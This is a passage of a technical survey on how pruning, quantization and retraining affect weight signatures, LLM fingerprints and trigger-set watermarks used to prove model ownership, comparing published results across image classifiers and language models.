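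| Weights deleted from the marked layer | Accuracy, no averaging | Correct bits, no averaging | Accuracy, with averaging | Correct bits, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 69.9% | 100% |
| 60% | 57.5% | 78.5% | 43.9% | 99.2% |
| 80% | 16.1% | 69.9% | 9.9% | 99.2% |

NeuralMark's decision threshold is 88.28% correct bits. With averaging, the signature passes easily even when the classifier gets nine out of ten images wrong. When the scheme reads single weights instead of averages, the signature falls below the threshold somewhere between 40% and 60% deletion, while accuracy falls from about 72% to 58%. If the signature fails soon after 40%, an attacker could get a usable classifier with no valid mark. Because of the lack of averaging, this is the only one of these image-classifier tests where the amount of pruning that removes the signature may be close to the amount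 that makes the classifier unusable.

The number of selection rounds has a similar, smaller effect. Each round discards about half of the candidate weights, so four rounds leave roughly a sixteenth of the layer and eight leave less than half a percent. With more rounds, each average covers fewer weights, and Yao and colleagues found that resistance to pruning declined slightly. More rounds also make the marked weights harder for an attacker to find, so the owner has to balance secrecy against resistance to pruning.

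### Tests on language models

Another reason magnitude pruning is a weak attack on large language models is that it ruins them at low sparsity, as it did with OPT-175B. An attacker would more likely use Wanda or SparseGPT, but the published tests of signatures in language models mostly use cruder methods.

*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes a signature for models that several developers modify in turn. Each developer adds their own 32 bits. Each bit is the sign of a sum of many weights, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the developer's key. The scheme repeats the bits in several weight matrices and combines the readings, counting sums further from zero more heavily.

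They put four such signatures, each 32 bits long, into OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and then deleted weights at random. All 128 bits survived when 20% or 40% of the weights were deleted. At 60%, two signatures were intact, one had a single wrong bit and one had five. All four still passed, because their rule accepts a claim with at least 24 of 32 bits correct. If the bits of an unmarked model behave like coin flips, it would match at least 27 bits, the lowest score of the four, about once in 18,000 tries.

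Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the pruned models worked. At 60% random deletion they probably didn't work at all, given how badly a larger model from the same family performed after magnitude pruning. The 40% result is more useful because random deletion at that rate removes about 40% of the squared weight, far more than the 7% that magnitude pruning would remove at 50% under the bell-curve assumption. Wanda removes an amount somewhere between the two, because it also considers the size of each weight's input. A signature of this type would therefore probably survive Wanda at 50%, though a direct test would be better evidence. The effect of SparseGPT is harder to predict because it also adjusts the weights it keeps.

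The result is less reassuring for a mark that sits in only a few rows. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put such a mark in the embedding matrix, which has one row of weights for every token. They alter 50 rows so that multiplying them by a matrix derived from the model's other weights gives values close to zero. To check a suspect model, the owner tests whether these products are still unusually small compared with those from randomly rearranged rows.

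Guo and colleagues tested Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B, which have between 2 and 8 billion weights. They zeroed between 10% and 90% of the neurons across each model, in steps of 20 percentage points. At 10%, the owner could still detect the mark nearly every time. Beyond 30%, detection declined, but so did accuracy on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They conclude that the lost detections don't matter, because the models had stopped being useful.

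That is fair for the pruning method the paper used. But the mark and the model declined over the same range, so the result depends heavily on how much that method damages the model. A method that kept accuracy high at 50% pruning could leave an attacker with a working model and a weakened mark. The paper lists putting the mark in several layers as a way to make it more resistant to pruning.

Two other tests found much wider margins:

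- *SEAL* (2025) marks low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that people train to adapt a large model without changing its original weights. This was a true smallest-first test. The attacker had to zero 99.9% of the adapter's weights to remove the mark, and performance on the adapter's task suffered severely. Part of the margin comes from the length of the mark, about 100,000 bits. If the owner simply counted matching bits, about 50.5% agreement would be enough to meet the paper's significance level of 1 in 2,000.
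- *MeMark* (2026) tested SpikeGPT, a language model whose units communicate in pulses. All 20 marks survived 90% pruning, while the model's loss on unseen text rose from about 5.05 to 46.2. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only about 10.8. The owner reads this mark from the model's internal activity, not from its weights, so it is not a signature in the strict sense.

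### Where a signature is fragile

Spreading each bit over many weights protects it. Uchida and colleagues also tried keys that tie each bit to a single average or to the difference between two averages, but both worked worse than the random key even before pruning. The classifier's test error was 8.21% and 8.37%, respectively, compared with 7.97% for the random key, and the remaining penalty was more than a hundred times larger.

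Concentrated marks of this kind would not necessarily be vulnerable to magnitude pruning. When each bit depended on one average, training made many of the weights so large that they formed a visible peak near 2, and pruning the smallest weights first would remove these last. However, anyone who plots the layer's weights can see the peak and delete the weights that form it. The random key left the distribution almost unchanged. Uchida and colleagues used that key for all their later tests, so they never pruned a network with a concentrated mark.

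The smallest weights would be a worse place to hide a signature because magnitude pruning deletes them first, even though the model depends on them least. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by ranking the weights in each row and editing only the top 75%. Their score multiplies a weight's absolute value by a factor that is the same across the whole row, so it selects the largest weights in each row. Pruning the smallest quarter of every row would miss almost all the edits.

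A signature is also at risk in parts of a model that contribute little to its output, whatever the size of their weights. Guo and colleagues considered marking the rows of rarely used tokens, which would disturb the model least. They chose random rows instead, because an attacker could remove the rare tokens from the vocabulary and lose only the ability to handle unfamiliar text.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* tested a similar attack on models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The attacker deletes the experts the model seldom uses, suspecting that they contain the mark. The copy of the mark that the owner reads from the weights stayed fully readable at every deletion rate in all five models. That copy is in the attention weights, which process every token, so removing them would harm the model more than removing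 a rarely used expert.

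## Structured pruning and marks that depend on layer shape

Deleting a single channel can stop an owner from reading a signature, even if nearly all of the marked weights survive. Structured pruning closes the gaps it leaves, so the owner's key may no longer match the layer's shape. The owner then has to work out which rows or columns are missing.

### Why the key no longer fits

In the layer that Uchida and colleagues marked in 2017, each of the 64 filters has nine weights for each of 64 input channels. The key has one column for each of the 576 averages across filters. Whether it still fits after structured pruning depends on what the pruning removed:

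- **Filters in the marked layer.** If 16 filters disappear, the owner averages the other 48 and still gets 576 numbers. The key fits, although the averages change somewhat.
- **Input channels.** Deleting a filter in one layer also deletes an input channel in the next. Each lost channel takes nine averages with it, and the key no longer fits.
- **Attention heads.** These are the parts of a language model that decide which earlier tokens to draw on. Removing a head deletes a block of rows or columns from several matrices, so a key written for those matrices no longer fits.
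- **Whole layers.** If the signature was only in the deleted layer, it is gone. If pruning deleted a different layer, the marked layer keeps its shape but may have a new position in the network.

Suppose pruning removes 16 of the 64 input channels. The owner now has 48 × 9 = 432 averages, but each row of the key still has 576 numbers, so the multiplication is undefined. Using only the first 432 columns of the key doesn't help. If channel 5 was removed, channel 6 takes its place, and every average from there on is multiplied by the wrong key number. With a random key, most of the resulting sum is noise.

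### Matching the surviving channels

An owner who kept the original marked model can find the missing channels by comparing the two models' weights. In this layer, each input channel has 576 weights, nine in each of the 64 filters. The owner can compare two channels by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if their weights are proportional. Immediately after pruning, a surviving channel has the same weights as before, so its similarity to the original is 1. Two channels with independent random weights would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the right match is easy to identify.

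In the example, the fifth remaining channel would match the original channel 6. Once all 48 channels have a match, the owner puts zeros in the 16 gaps and reads the signature as usual.

The gaps still cause some bit errors, because a missing channel removes nine averages completely, whereas scattered deletions only weaken them. If the mark dominates the averages and all the sums start equally far from zero, losing a random quarter of the channels would flip roughly 7 of the 256 bits, and losing half would flip roughly 34. Both are well below the 89 errors allowed at a false-match rate of one in a million.

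Matching is harder if pruning has also removed or reordered the filters, because the weights within each channel no longer line up either. The owner can then start at the first layer, whose inputs are the red, green and blue values of the image. Matching that layer's filters gives the order of the next layer's input channels, and so on through the network. The owner can also run the same images through both models and pair the channels whose outputs are similar.

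The owner must work out which channels are missing without using the signature. There are about 490 trillion ways to remove 16 of 64 channels, so if each guess has nearly a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match, hundreds of millions of guesses would falsely match the signature in an unmarked model.

Some forms of compression leave no channels to match to the original model's. SliceGPT, a structured pruning method for language models, rotates the model's internal representation before cutting it down, so each remaining column is a mixture of many original ones. The owner would have to estimate the rotation before trying to match columns. Distillation trains a new network, so it leaves no channels to align with the original's.

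Recovery training also makes matching less certain, though perhaps not by much. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B, a descendant trained on another 500 billion tokens, still had a cosine similarity of 0.53. In the example layer, a similarity of 0.5 would be about twelve times the typical score of two unrelated channels. The signature itself may be more fragile, because many small changes can add up to flip a bit even if every channel is still easy to recognise.

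### Measuring similarity after the shape has changed

Studies of intrinsic fingerprints have measured how structured pruning interferes with weight comparisons. These fingerprints contain no planted bits, so the studies provide indirect evidence about signatures, but the owner faces the same alignment problem with both.

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two weight-based measures that later studies call PCS and ICS. PCS is the cosine similarity between two models' weights, with each model's weights arranged as one long vector. Zeng and colleagues found that the direction of this vector changes little during further training, but that an attacker can change it completely by reordering or rotating the weights, without affecting the model's performance.

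ICS avoids this by comparing products of weight matrices in which such changes cancel out. One of these products has the form

E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ

where E holds the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model) of a chosen set of tokens, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, which control attention. With 4,096 tokens, the result is always a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, however wide the model is. ICS can therefore compare models of different widths, while PCS needs each weight to have a counterpart.

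Three newer methods also produce fingerprints that don't depend on a model's width:

- **SELF**, from Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, multiplies the query and key matrices together in two ways. From each of the first eight layers it keeps the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other. Both kinds of number describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, and neither changes when someone reorders the weights consistently. SELF scales the values and adds up the differences between two models. A total below 24 counts as a match.
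- **AttnDiff**, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how each attention head's pattern changes within a pair and summarises the change in three numbers. It then checks whether two models find the same pairs similar to one another, so they need not have the same number of heads.
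- **TrFP**, from Tang and colleagues, follows 200 inputs through the model. At each layer it records how much the internal representation changed, how that differs from the change at the previous layer, and how far the representation has moved in total. It matches layers by relative depth, so halfway through one model corresponds to halfway through the other.

All three papers tested the Sheared-LLaMA models, which are versions of Llama-2-7B pruned from 7 billion weights to 1.3 or 2.7 billion and then trained further. Tang and colleagues measured the PCS, ICS and TrFP scores in the table. The SELF and AttnDiff scores come from those methods' own papers.

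| Model | PCS | ICS | SELF distance | AttnDiff | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, pruned only | 0.02 | 0.45 | 23.3 | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| 1.3B, trained further | 0.02 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.994 | 0.89 |
| 2.7B, pruned only | 0.03 | 0.57 | 11.0 | 0.993 | 0.91 |
| 2.7B, trained further | 0.03 | 0.41 | 9.8 | 0.995 | 0.91 |

PCS scores fell almost to zero, and ICS stayed below 0.58. AttnDiff scored at least 0.9879 on every pruned model in its paper, which also reports a PCS of 0 and an ICS between 0.35 and 0.61 for the Sheared-LLaMA models. The *SELF* paper gives the same PCS and ICS figures to four decimal places but took them from an earlier study, so the new measurements by Tang and colleagues are the better independent check.

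The change of shape, more than the amount of pruning, seems to cause PCS to collapse. In tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, three versions of Llama-2-7B with unstructured pruning all had a PCS of about 0.96 and an ICS of about 0.95.

PCS can be near zero even when the surviving weights have not changed. When Tang and colleagues reordered the internal dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B without changing what the model computes, PCS fell to 0.04 while ICS stayed at 1.

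Even a small mismatch may be enough. *SELF* reports a figure of 0.025 for WizardMath-7B, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, but Tang and colleagues measured 0.9996 after aligning corresponding weights. The gap is probably due to an extra token in WizardMath's vocabulary. If the comparison lists all the weights in order, one extra row in the embedding matrix shifts every weight after it.

Recovery training weakened the 1.3B model's match on ICS, which fell from 0.45 to 0.29, but strengthened it on SELF distance, which fell from 23.3 (barely a match) to 16.8. SELF uses only attention weights from the first eight layers, whereas Tang and colleagues computed ICS from the last two layers. Training may have changed the later layers more, but the two measures differ in too many ways to be sure.

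### Pruning until the model stops working

The Sheared-LLaMA comparisons involve finished models, so they don't show whether a fingerprint fails before or after the model becomes useless. Zhang, Xu and Zheng tested this by pruning increasing amounts of Llama-2-7B with SliceGPT. They considered the model useless above a perplexity of 60 on PTB, a collection of newspaper text, because much older and smaller language models do better than that.

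At a pruning ratio of 0.25, the model was already past this limit and no longer useful by this measure, but SELF still identified it. This result is based on perplexity on one data set, and the model had no recovery training. An attacker might make the model useful again by retraining it, though the Sheared-LLaMA results suggest that SELF could still identify it.

SliceGPT rotates the model's internal representation before cutting it. The rotation doesn't change the singular values or eigenvalues that SELF uses, so only the cut affects them, which helps explain why SELF is robust to SliceGPT. SELF would be more vulnerable to an attacker who removed one of the first eight layers, because it would then compare the wrong layers. According to Tang and colleagues, the related method GhostSpec aligns layers before comparing models of different depths, and another, AWM, aligns the weights themselves.

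### High scores for unrelated models

A similarity of 0.99 is useful evidence only if unrelated models score much lower. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested AttnDiff on 36 descendants of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.25, it matched every descendant but also eight unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.9, it matched no unrelated models but missed eight descendants.

Tang and colleagues found a bigger problem with AttnDiff, which wrongly accepted 71% of 672 unrelated pairs at a threshold of 0.5. A stricter threshold would help, since unrelated pairs scored 0.75 on average and related pairs 0.99. PCS, ICS and TrFP had no false matches at 0.5, and TrFP also recognised all 98 related pairs.

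Part of the problem may be centred kernel alignment, the formula AttnDiff uses to compare models. Tang and colleagues applied it to two independent sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers. The similarity should have been close to zero, but it came out at 0.976. A corrected version of the formula gave 0.001. AttnDiff has only 60 samples of 3,072 numbers for Llama-2-7B, so it could have the same bias.

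An ICS score of 0.29 fails a threshold of 0.5, but it is far above the 0.003 average for unrelated pairs in the tests by Tang and colleagues, so an owner could argue for a lower threshold. In the AttnDiff paper's tests, however, ICS wrongly accepted 5 of 33 unrelated models at a threshold of 0.25. The right threshold evidently depends on the implementation and the models being compared.

*Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench, a shared benchmark for making such differences easier to see. The benchmark contains 149 versions of seven base models, covering 13 kinds of modification, including fine-tuning and quantization. On 65 of these versions, SELF classified 99.6% of pairs correctly and ICS 98.3%. These scores pool different modifications, so they don't show how well either method handles structured pruning.

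Methods that only query a model avoid the shape problem but are much less reliable. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested such a method on LeaFBench with 200 queries per model. At a false-match rate of 1%, it recognised only 37% of related pairs. *SetPrint* (2026) later compared 13 source models with LeaFBench's 149 model versions, and *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the benchmark to models that process images as well as text, including both pruning and quantization among the modifications.

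### Quantization without a change of shape

Quantization changes the values of the weights but normally keeps the logical shape of each matrix, so it should disturb these comparisons less than structured pruning does. At both 8 and 4 bits, the SELF distance was 0.016 for Llama-2-7B and 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B, far below the threshold of 24. It is surprising that the distances were the same at both bit widths, because 4-bit rounding changes the weights much more, so the figures may not reflect the full effect of rounding.

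Tang and colleagues tested three models quantized with GPTQ. AttnDiff scored at least 0.98, and TrFP scored between 0.83 and 0.92. ICS scored about 0.98 or higher for two of the models but only 0.007 for OLMo-2-7B, so a weight-based comparison can fail even when no channels are missing. PCS couldn't compare the models because GPTQ stores the weights in a different form.

### Removal or a harder check?

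If a pruned model still contains most of the marked weights but the key no longer matches the layer's shape, researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the attack has removed the mark.

This arguably counts as removal under the test Lukas and colleagues use, which is whether the recovered mark reaches a decision threshold. An extraction procedure that stops with an error recovers nothing, so it cannot reach the threshold. Deleting one channel of 64 would probably reduce an image classifier's accuracy only slightly, so by this test the mark is nearly always lost while the model still works. An automatic scan of thousands of public models would also miss the copy, unless the software included a matching step.

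Letting owners adjust their method after seeing the suspect model is also risky. Zhang, Xu and Zheng showed this with HuRef, whose fingerprint depends on a choice of input tokens. By searching for suitable tokens, they raised the similarity between the fingerprints of Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without changing either model. An owner who could freely choose how to align channels might produce equally misleading evidence.

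However, the information is still in the weights, and the thief has only rearranged it. Shao, Li and colleagues count a model as derived from another if it inherits a substantial part of the other's learned weights, regardless of later changes. By that standard, the pruned model is a copy. Pruning makes the owner's job harder, but the job is still possible if an ordinary comparison of weights can restore the original order.

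The second view is more convincing if the owner fixes the matching procedure in advance and measures its false-match rate on unrelated models. On this view, pruning has removed the signature only if the owner still can't read enough bits after matching. This would happen if pruning removed the only marked layer or if recovery training changed too many bits. Repeating the signature across several layers would help protect against the loss of a marked layer.

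A close match between 48 channels of the suspect model and 48 channels of the owner's model is already strong evidence of copying, even without the signature. The signature can still show whose key the model carries or, if each customer received a different key, which customer's copy leaked. But to read it after matching, whoever checks the claim needs access to the owner's original weights as well as the key.

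## Pruning trigger-set watermarks in image classifiers

An owner verifies a trigger-set watermark by checking the classifier's outputs on the trigger images, so pruning matters only if it changes those outputs. In most published tests, magnitude pruning ruins the classifier before it removes the watermark. But magnitude pruning is a weak attack on these watermarks. Methods that weaken the parts of the network not needed to classify ordinary images, and then retrain it, have removed several well-known trigger-set watermarks while lowering accuracy by a few percentage points or less.

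### How a classifier learns the planted answers

Adi and colleagues embedded their mark by adding two trigger images to every batch, the small group of training images a network processes before each adjustment of its weights. Two worked better than four or eight. On ordinary images, the marked classifiers scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.4% without a mark, and 73.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.0%.

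An owner can also watermark a trained classifier by training it further with the trigger set included. In Adi and colleagues' tests, watermarks added this way never withstood fine-tuning better than those included from the start, and one form of fine-tuning badly damaged them on CIFAR-100.

Also in 2018, Jialong Zhang and colleagues proposed three other kinds of trigger, which Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*. *Content* triggers are training images with the same text, such as "TEST", in the same place. *Noise* triggers are training images with a fixed pattern of random noise. *Unrelated* triggers are images from outside the classifier's subject.

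Content and noise triggers share a single planted label, and the watermark has to work on any image that carries the pattern. A small group of neurons that detects the pattern could therefore be enough for every trigger. Adi's watermark uses a fixed set of 100 dissimilar images with random labels, so no single detector could produce all the planted labels.

### Where the planted behaviour might sit

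Each neuron in a classifier responds to some feature of the image, and its activation measures how strongly it responds. Large networks have more weights than their task requires, which leaves two main possibilities for the planted behaviour:

- **Shared neurons.** The planted answers depend on the same neurons and weights that the classifier uses for ordinary images.
- **Quiet neurons.** The planted answers depend on neurons that triggers activate but ordinary images rarely do.

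Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, argue that a few convolutional filters respond so strongly to a trigger that they overwhelm the signal from the real object in the picture. As evidence, they note that Adi's watermark largely survives when only the final layers are retrained, so the response must start earlier in the network. That inference about depth is reasonable, but it doesn't show that those filters are inactive on ordinary images.

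Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the activations directly in *DeepTracer*. In a small classifier carrying Adi's mark, the abstract images and ordinary images activated separate groups of neurons. Yang and colleagues designed their own triggers to avoid this separation. Each trigger consists of four ordinary images, each from a different class, shrunk and tiled into one picture. The triggers share one planted label, and an extra term in the training loss pulls their outputs towards those of ordinary images with that label. These triggers activated nearly the same neurons as ordinary images.

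Activation maps show which neurons respond, but not which ones the classifier's output depends on. Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They sent public photographs to watermarked CIFAR-10 classifiers and trained a new network to reproduce the classifiers' class probabilities. If the watermark depended entirely on neurons that these photographs never activated, the probabilities would contain no trace of it, and the new network's trigger accuracy would be like that of an unwatermarked classifier. The table shows trigger accuracy at each stage.

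| Mark | Unmarked classifier | Marked classifier | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 6.4% | 99.2% | 8.0% |
| Noise | 9.5% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Adi's abstract images | 9.7% | 100% | 43.8% |
| Unrelated | 18.6% | 100% | 56.9% |
| DeepTracer | 0% | 100% | 98.8% |

The copies were between 76% and 81% accurate on ordinary images. The content and noise marks hardly carried over, as one would expect if they depended on quiet neurons. DeepTracer carried over almost completely, and the other two fell in between. DeepTracer scored high partly because Yang and colleagues kept only the triggers that worked best on a practice copy, but it still scored 94.6% without that step.

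The intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Adi's mark may share some neurons with the classification task, or the public photographs may have been varied enough to activate some neurons that CIFAR-10 images leave quiet. Either way, trigger-set marks seem to occupy different parts of the network, so one pruning result can't be generalized to all of them.

### What each possibility predicts

Pruning a neuron removes its contribution to the class scores, which is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. *Fine-pruning*, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018 as a defence against malicious backdoors, removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then retrains the network on clean images. Removing these neurons does little damage to ordinary performance because they contribute little to the scores for clean images. The damage to the watermark depends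 on how strongly they respond to trigger images.

Suppose a layer has four neurons with equal outgoing weights and the following average activations:

| Neuron | Ordinary images | Triggers, if neurons are shared | Triggers, if they use quiet neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Fine-pruning would remove neurons C and D first because they are the quietest on ordinary images. This removes about 1% of the total activation on ordinary images. On trigger images, it removes about 2% if they share the ordinary neurons, but 92% if they rely on the quiet ones. Retraining then repairs the small loss on ordinary images, but the retraining data includes no triggers, so it gives the network no reason to relearn the planted answers.

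Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, regardless of neuron activations. If the watermark shares its weights with the main task, pruning should harm both. If it instead relies on neurons that rarely activate on ordinary inputs, the result depends on how large their weights are. Adi's training method includes triggers in every batch, which continually reinforces those weights, so they could well be large. Magnitude pruning would then spare them, and the watermark would survive pruning that ruins the classifier's accuracy on its main task.

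A mark can therefore survive magnitude pruning at any rate that leaves the classifier usable and still be easy to remove with fine-pruning.

### Results for magnitude pruning

Yang and colleagues deleted the smallest weights from their marked classifiers at rates from 0% to 100%. They counted the mark as present if trigger accuracy exceeded 20%, a threshold they chose by testing marked and unmarked classifiers. Unmarked classifiers scored below 8%, even when their owners had used similar tiled triggers.

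Sun, Xue and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *Protecting the Intellectual Properties of Deep Neural Networks with an Additional Class*. They watermark a ten-class classifier by adding an eleventh class and training the model to assign 100 unrelated images to it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, these trigger images are photographs of apples.

| Mark | Data set | Accuracy before pruning | Pruning rate | Trigger accuracy | Accuracy after pruning |
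|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Fashion-MNIST | 90.4% | Below 60% | Above 91% | Drops sharply beyond 60% |
| Extra class | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | Below 60% | Above 99% | Drops sharply beyond 60% |
| DeepTracer | Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 100% | Mark removed | Unusable |
| DeepTracer | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 90% | Mark removed | Unusable |
| DeepTracer | CIFAR-100 | 50.7% | 100% | Mark removed | Unusable |

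Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. In all five cases, the classifier stopped being useful before the mark disappeared.

The two requirements are not equally strict, though. Suppose pruning reduces ordinary accuracy and trigger accuracy by the same proportion. When the classifier has lost a tenth of its accuracy, the limit that Choi and colleagues set for a usable copy, trigger accuracy would be 90%. It would have to fall another 70 points to reach DeepTracer's threshold. For the mark to fail before the copy becomes unusable, trigger accuracy has to fall about eight times as fast as ordinary accuracy. Magnitude pruning is unlikely to cause such a gap by accident.

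The DeepTracer results at the highest pruning rates are also less informative than they seem. Deleting 100% of the weights leaves no working network. Shortly before that point, a damaged classifier may put nearly every image into one class. Since all DeepTracer triggers share one planted label, trigger accuracy could then be close to 100% or close to zero by chance.

Magnitude pruning doesn't test one weakness of the extra-class watermark. Anyone who can see the weights can count eleven outputs in a classifier that should have ten, and deleting the extra output would remove the watermark without changing the scores for the ordinary classes.

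By contrast, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022) found in *Free Fine-tuning* that a content watermark in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet failed verification at a pruning rate of 30%. The paper does not make clear whether they also fine-tuned the last layer in that test.

Adding the mark by fine-tuning a finished model cut accuracy from 70% to 43%, and only 83% of the triggers worked even before the attack. The result is therefore weak evidence about well-trained trigger sets. It does suggest that the margin depends on how the owner embeds the mark, which fits Adi and colleagues' finding that marks added late can be more fragile.

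Wang and colleagues leave the protected classifier unchanged. They train a separate small network to recognise the triggers and add its outputs to the classifier's. At 30% pruning, trigger accuracy averaged more than 98.6% across six ImageNet classifiers. In a separate test on one of them, trigger accuracy was above 74% at 40% pruning.

This design is an extreme case of separating the two tasks, because the added network has almost no effect on the output for ordinary images. Resistance to scattered weight deletions therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can inspect the model's structure, since they could disconnect the added network and recover the original classifier.

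### DeepTracer at low precision

Yang and colleagues also reduced the number of bits per weight. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by trigger accuracy.

| Bits per weight | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 91.4% / 100% | 85.3% / 100% | 50.8% / 100% |
| 4 | 90.6% / 100% | 81.3% / 100% | 44.3% / 100% |
| 3 | 25.7% / 69.4% | 76.4% / 100% | 1.8% / 84.1% |
| 2 | 10.2% / 58.0% | 10.0% / 0.1% | 1.0% / 0% |

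At 4 bits, every trigger still worked, and two of the three classifiers lost less than five points of accuracy. At 3 bits, accuracy was 65.7, 8.9 and 49.0 points lower than at 16 bits, but trigger accuracy stayed far above the 20% threshold on all three data sets.

Only the 3-bit result on CIFAR-10 is useful evidence of the watermark's strength. That classifier gave the planted label for every trigger and was still 76.4% accurate, just short of the 76.8% needed to keep 90% of its original accuracy. The other two classifiers no longer worked. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 1.8%, barely better than the 1% expected from random guessing.

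A high trigger score from a broken classifier is weak evidence of a watermark. On Fashion-MNIST, the 2-bit classifier gave the planted label to 58% of the triggers, even though its ordinary accuracy was at chance level. An unmarked classifier that collapsed towards the same label could also pass the test. The 20% threshold comes from working classifiers, so it does not limit false matches among broken ones.

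The watermark was more fragile in copies that an attacker had trained on the marked classifiers' answers. At 3 bits, trigger accuracy in the copies was 0% on Fashion-MNIST, 37.6% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on CIFAR-100, but their classification accuracy had also fallen to 10.0%, 12.0% and 1.4%. At 4 bits, trigger accuracy was at least 98.7% in every copy, even though the Fashion-MNIST copy's classification accuracy had already fallen from 87.2% to 53.8%.

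### Attacks that suppress the mark and then retrain

Shafieinejad and colleagues based an attack on the idea behind fine-pruning, but without deleting neurons. The attack first trains the marked classifier with a strong penalty on large weights. This *regularisation* shrinks the weights and makes the network less likely to keep behaviour that the training images don't support. The attack then fine-tunes the classifier to recover accuracy, using new images from the same subject area that the marked classifier itself has labelled. The attacker therefore needs neither the owner's training images nor correct labels.

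The tests covered content, noise and abstract-image watermarks. Final trigger accuracy was at most 1.4 points above chance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and at most 13 points above chance on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so chance is 10% and accuracy was at most 23%. With 100 triggers and random labels, an owner who accepts a false-match rate of one in a million needs 28% trigger accuracy, so the mark would fail.

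Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 1.0 point for the content mark, 0.4 for noise and 0.9 for abstract images. These figures come from the longer runs, which took 123 to 190 minutes, compared with 112 to 178 minutes to train the marked classifiers. A faster version took 20 to 33 minutes but lost more accuracy.

The attack looks easier in these experiments than it would be in practice, because the regularisation phase was stopped once trigger accuracy had fallen to about 10%. A real attacker doesn't have the triggers, so could not measure that accuracy.

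Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest substituting a second network that detects whether a classifier carries a watermark. They trained theirs on 294 marked and unmarked MNIST classifiers, and it correctly sorted 33 others using features such as the average weights in the first layer. An attacker would have to train a large collection of classifiers to build such a detector, or else guess how long to continue the attack.

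In an independent check on CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues found that regularisation followed by fine-tuning removed three of five marks: Adi's, the content mark and the unrelated mark. The noise mark and their own ChainMarks survived. On CIFAR-100, the attack removed none of the five, perhaps because with a hundred possible labels, far fewer triggers need to survive for a mark to beat chance.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that the choice of attack matters. The same three watermarks survived random pruning but failed against an attack that retrains the classifier, while the classifier kept at least 90% of its accuracy.

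Liu and colleagues found a similar separation with less data. They covered random rectangles of ordinary images with noise and trained the classifier to produce similar internal features with and without the rectangles. The aim was to stop a small foreign pattern from dominating the answer. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the version that measured the difference with cross-entropy gave these results:

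| Mark | Trigger accuracy before | Trigger accuracy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content (a small square) | 99.4% | 6.6% | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Noise | 100% | 0.8% | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| Unrelated images | 100% | 14.0% | 91.7% | 89.1% |

The same method failed against the content mark when it used a tenth of the training images, leaving trigger accuracy at 97.4%. The mark based on unrelated images was the hardest to remove completely, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the variety of those images. This fits the earlier argument that a hundred dissimilar images can't depend on a single detector.

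None of these methods deletes neurons, so they don't test fine-pruning itself. But their results are evidence against the idea that older trigger sets depend entirely on weights the main task also needs. If that were true, removing the planted answers should have lowered accuracy by much more than two or three points.

Watermarks that tie triggers to ordinary images can be harder to remove by pruning. In the 2021 comparison by Lukas and colleagues, fine-pruning failed to remove the entangled trigger set designed by Jia and colleagues on ImageNet. DeepTracer should resist fine-pruning for the same reason, because its triggers activate few neurons that ordinary images leave inactive. Yang and colleagues tested retraining, but without pruning. In the hardest case, they reset the last layer of the CIFAR-100 classifier and retrained the whole network. Trigger accuracy fell to 56.7%, still well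 above the threshold.

Choi and colleagues, by contrast, recommend noise-like triggers that are as unlike ordinary images as possible, because fine-tuning on ordinary images then leaves the planted behaviour intact. Their results support this for fine-tuning and even for regularisation. But this difference could make the watermark more vulnerable to fine-pruning, since the more separate the trigger neurons are, the easier they are to remove without harming the main task. An owner who wants to resist both attacks therefore can't rely on making the triggers as unusual as possible.

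### Why authors test the weaker kind of pruning

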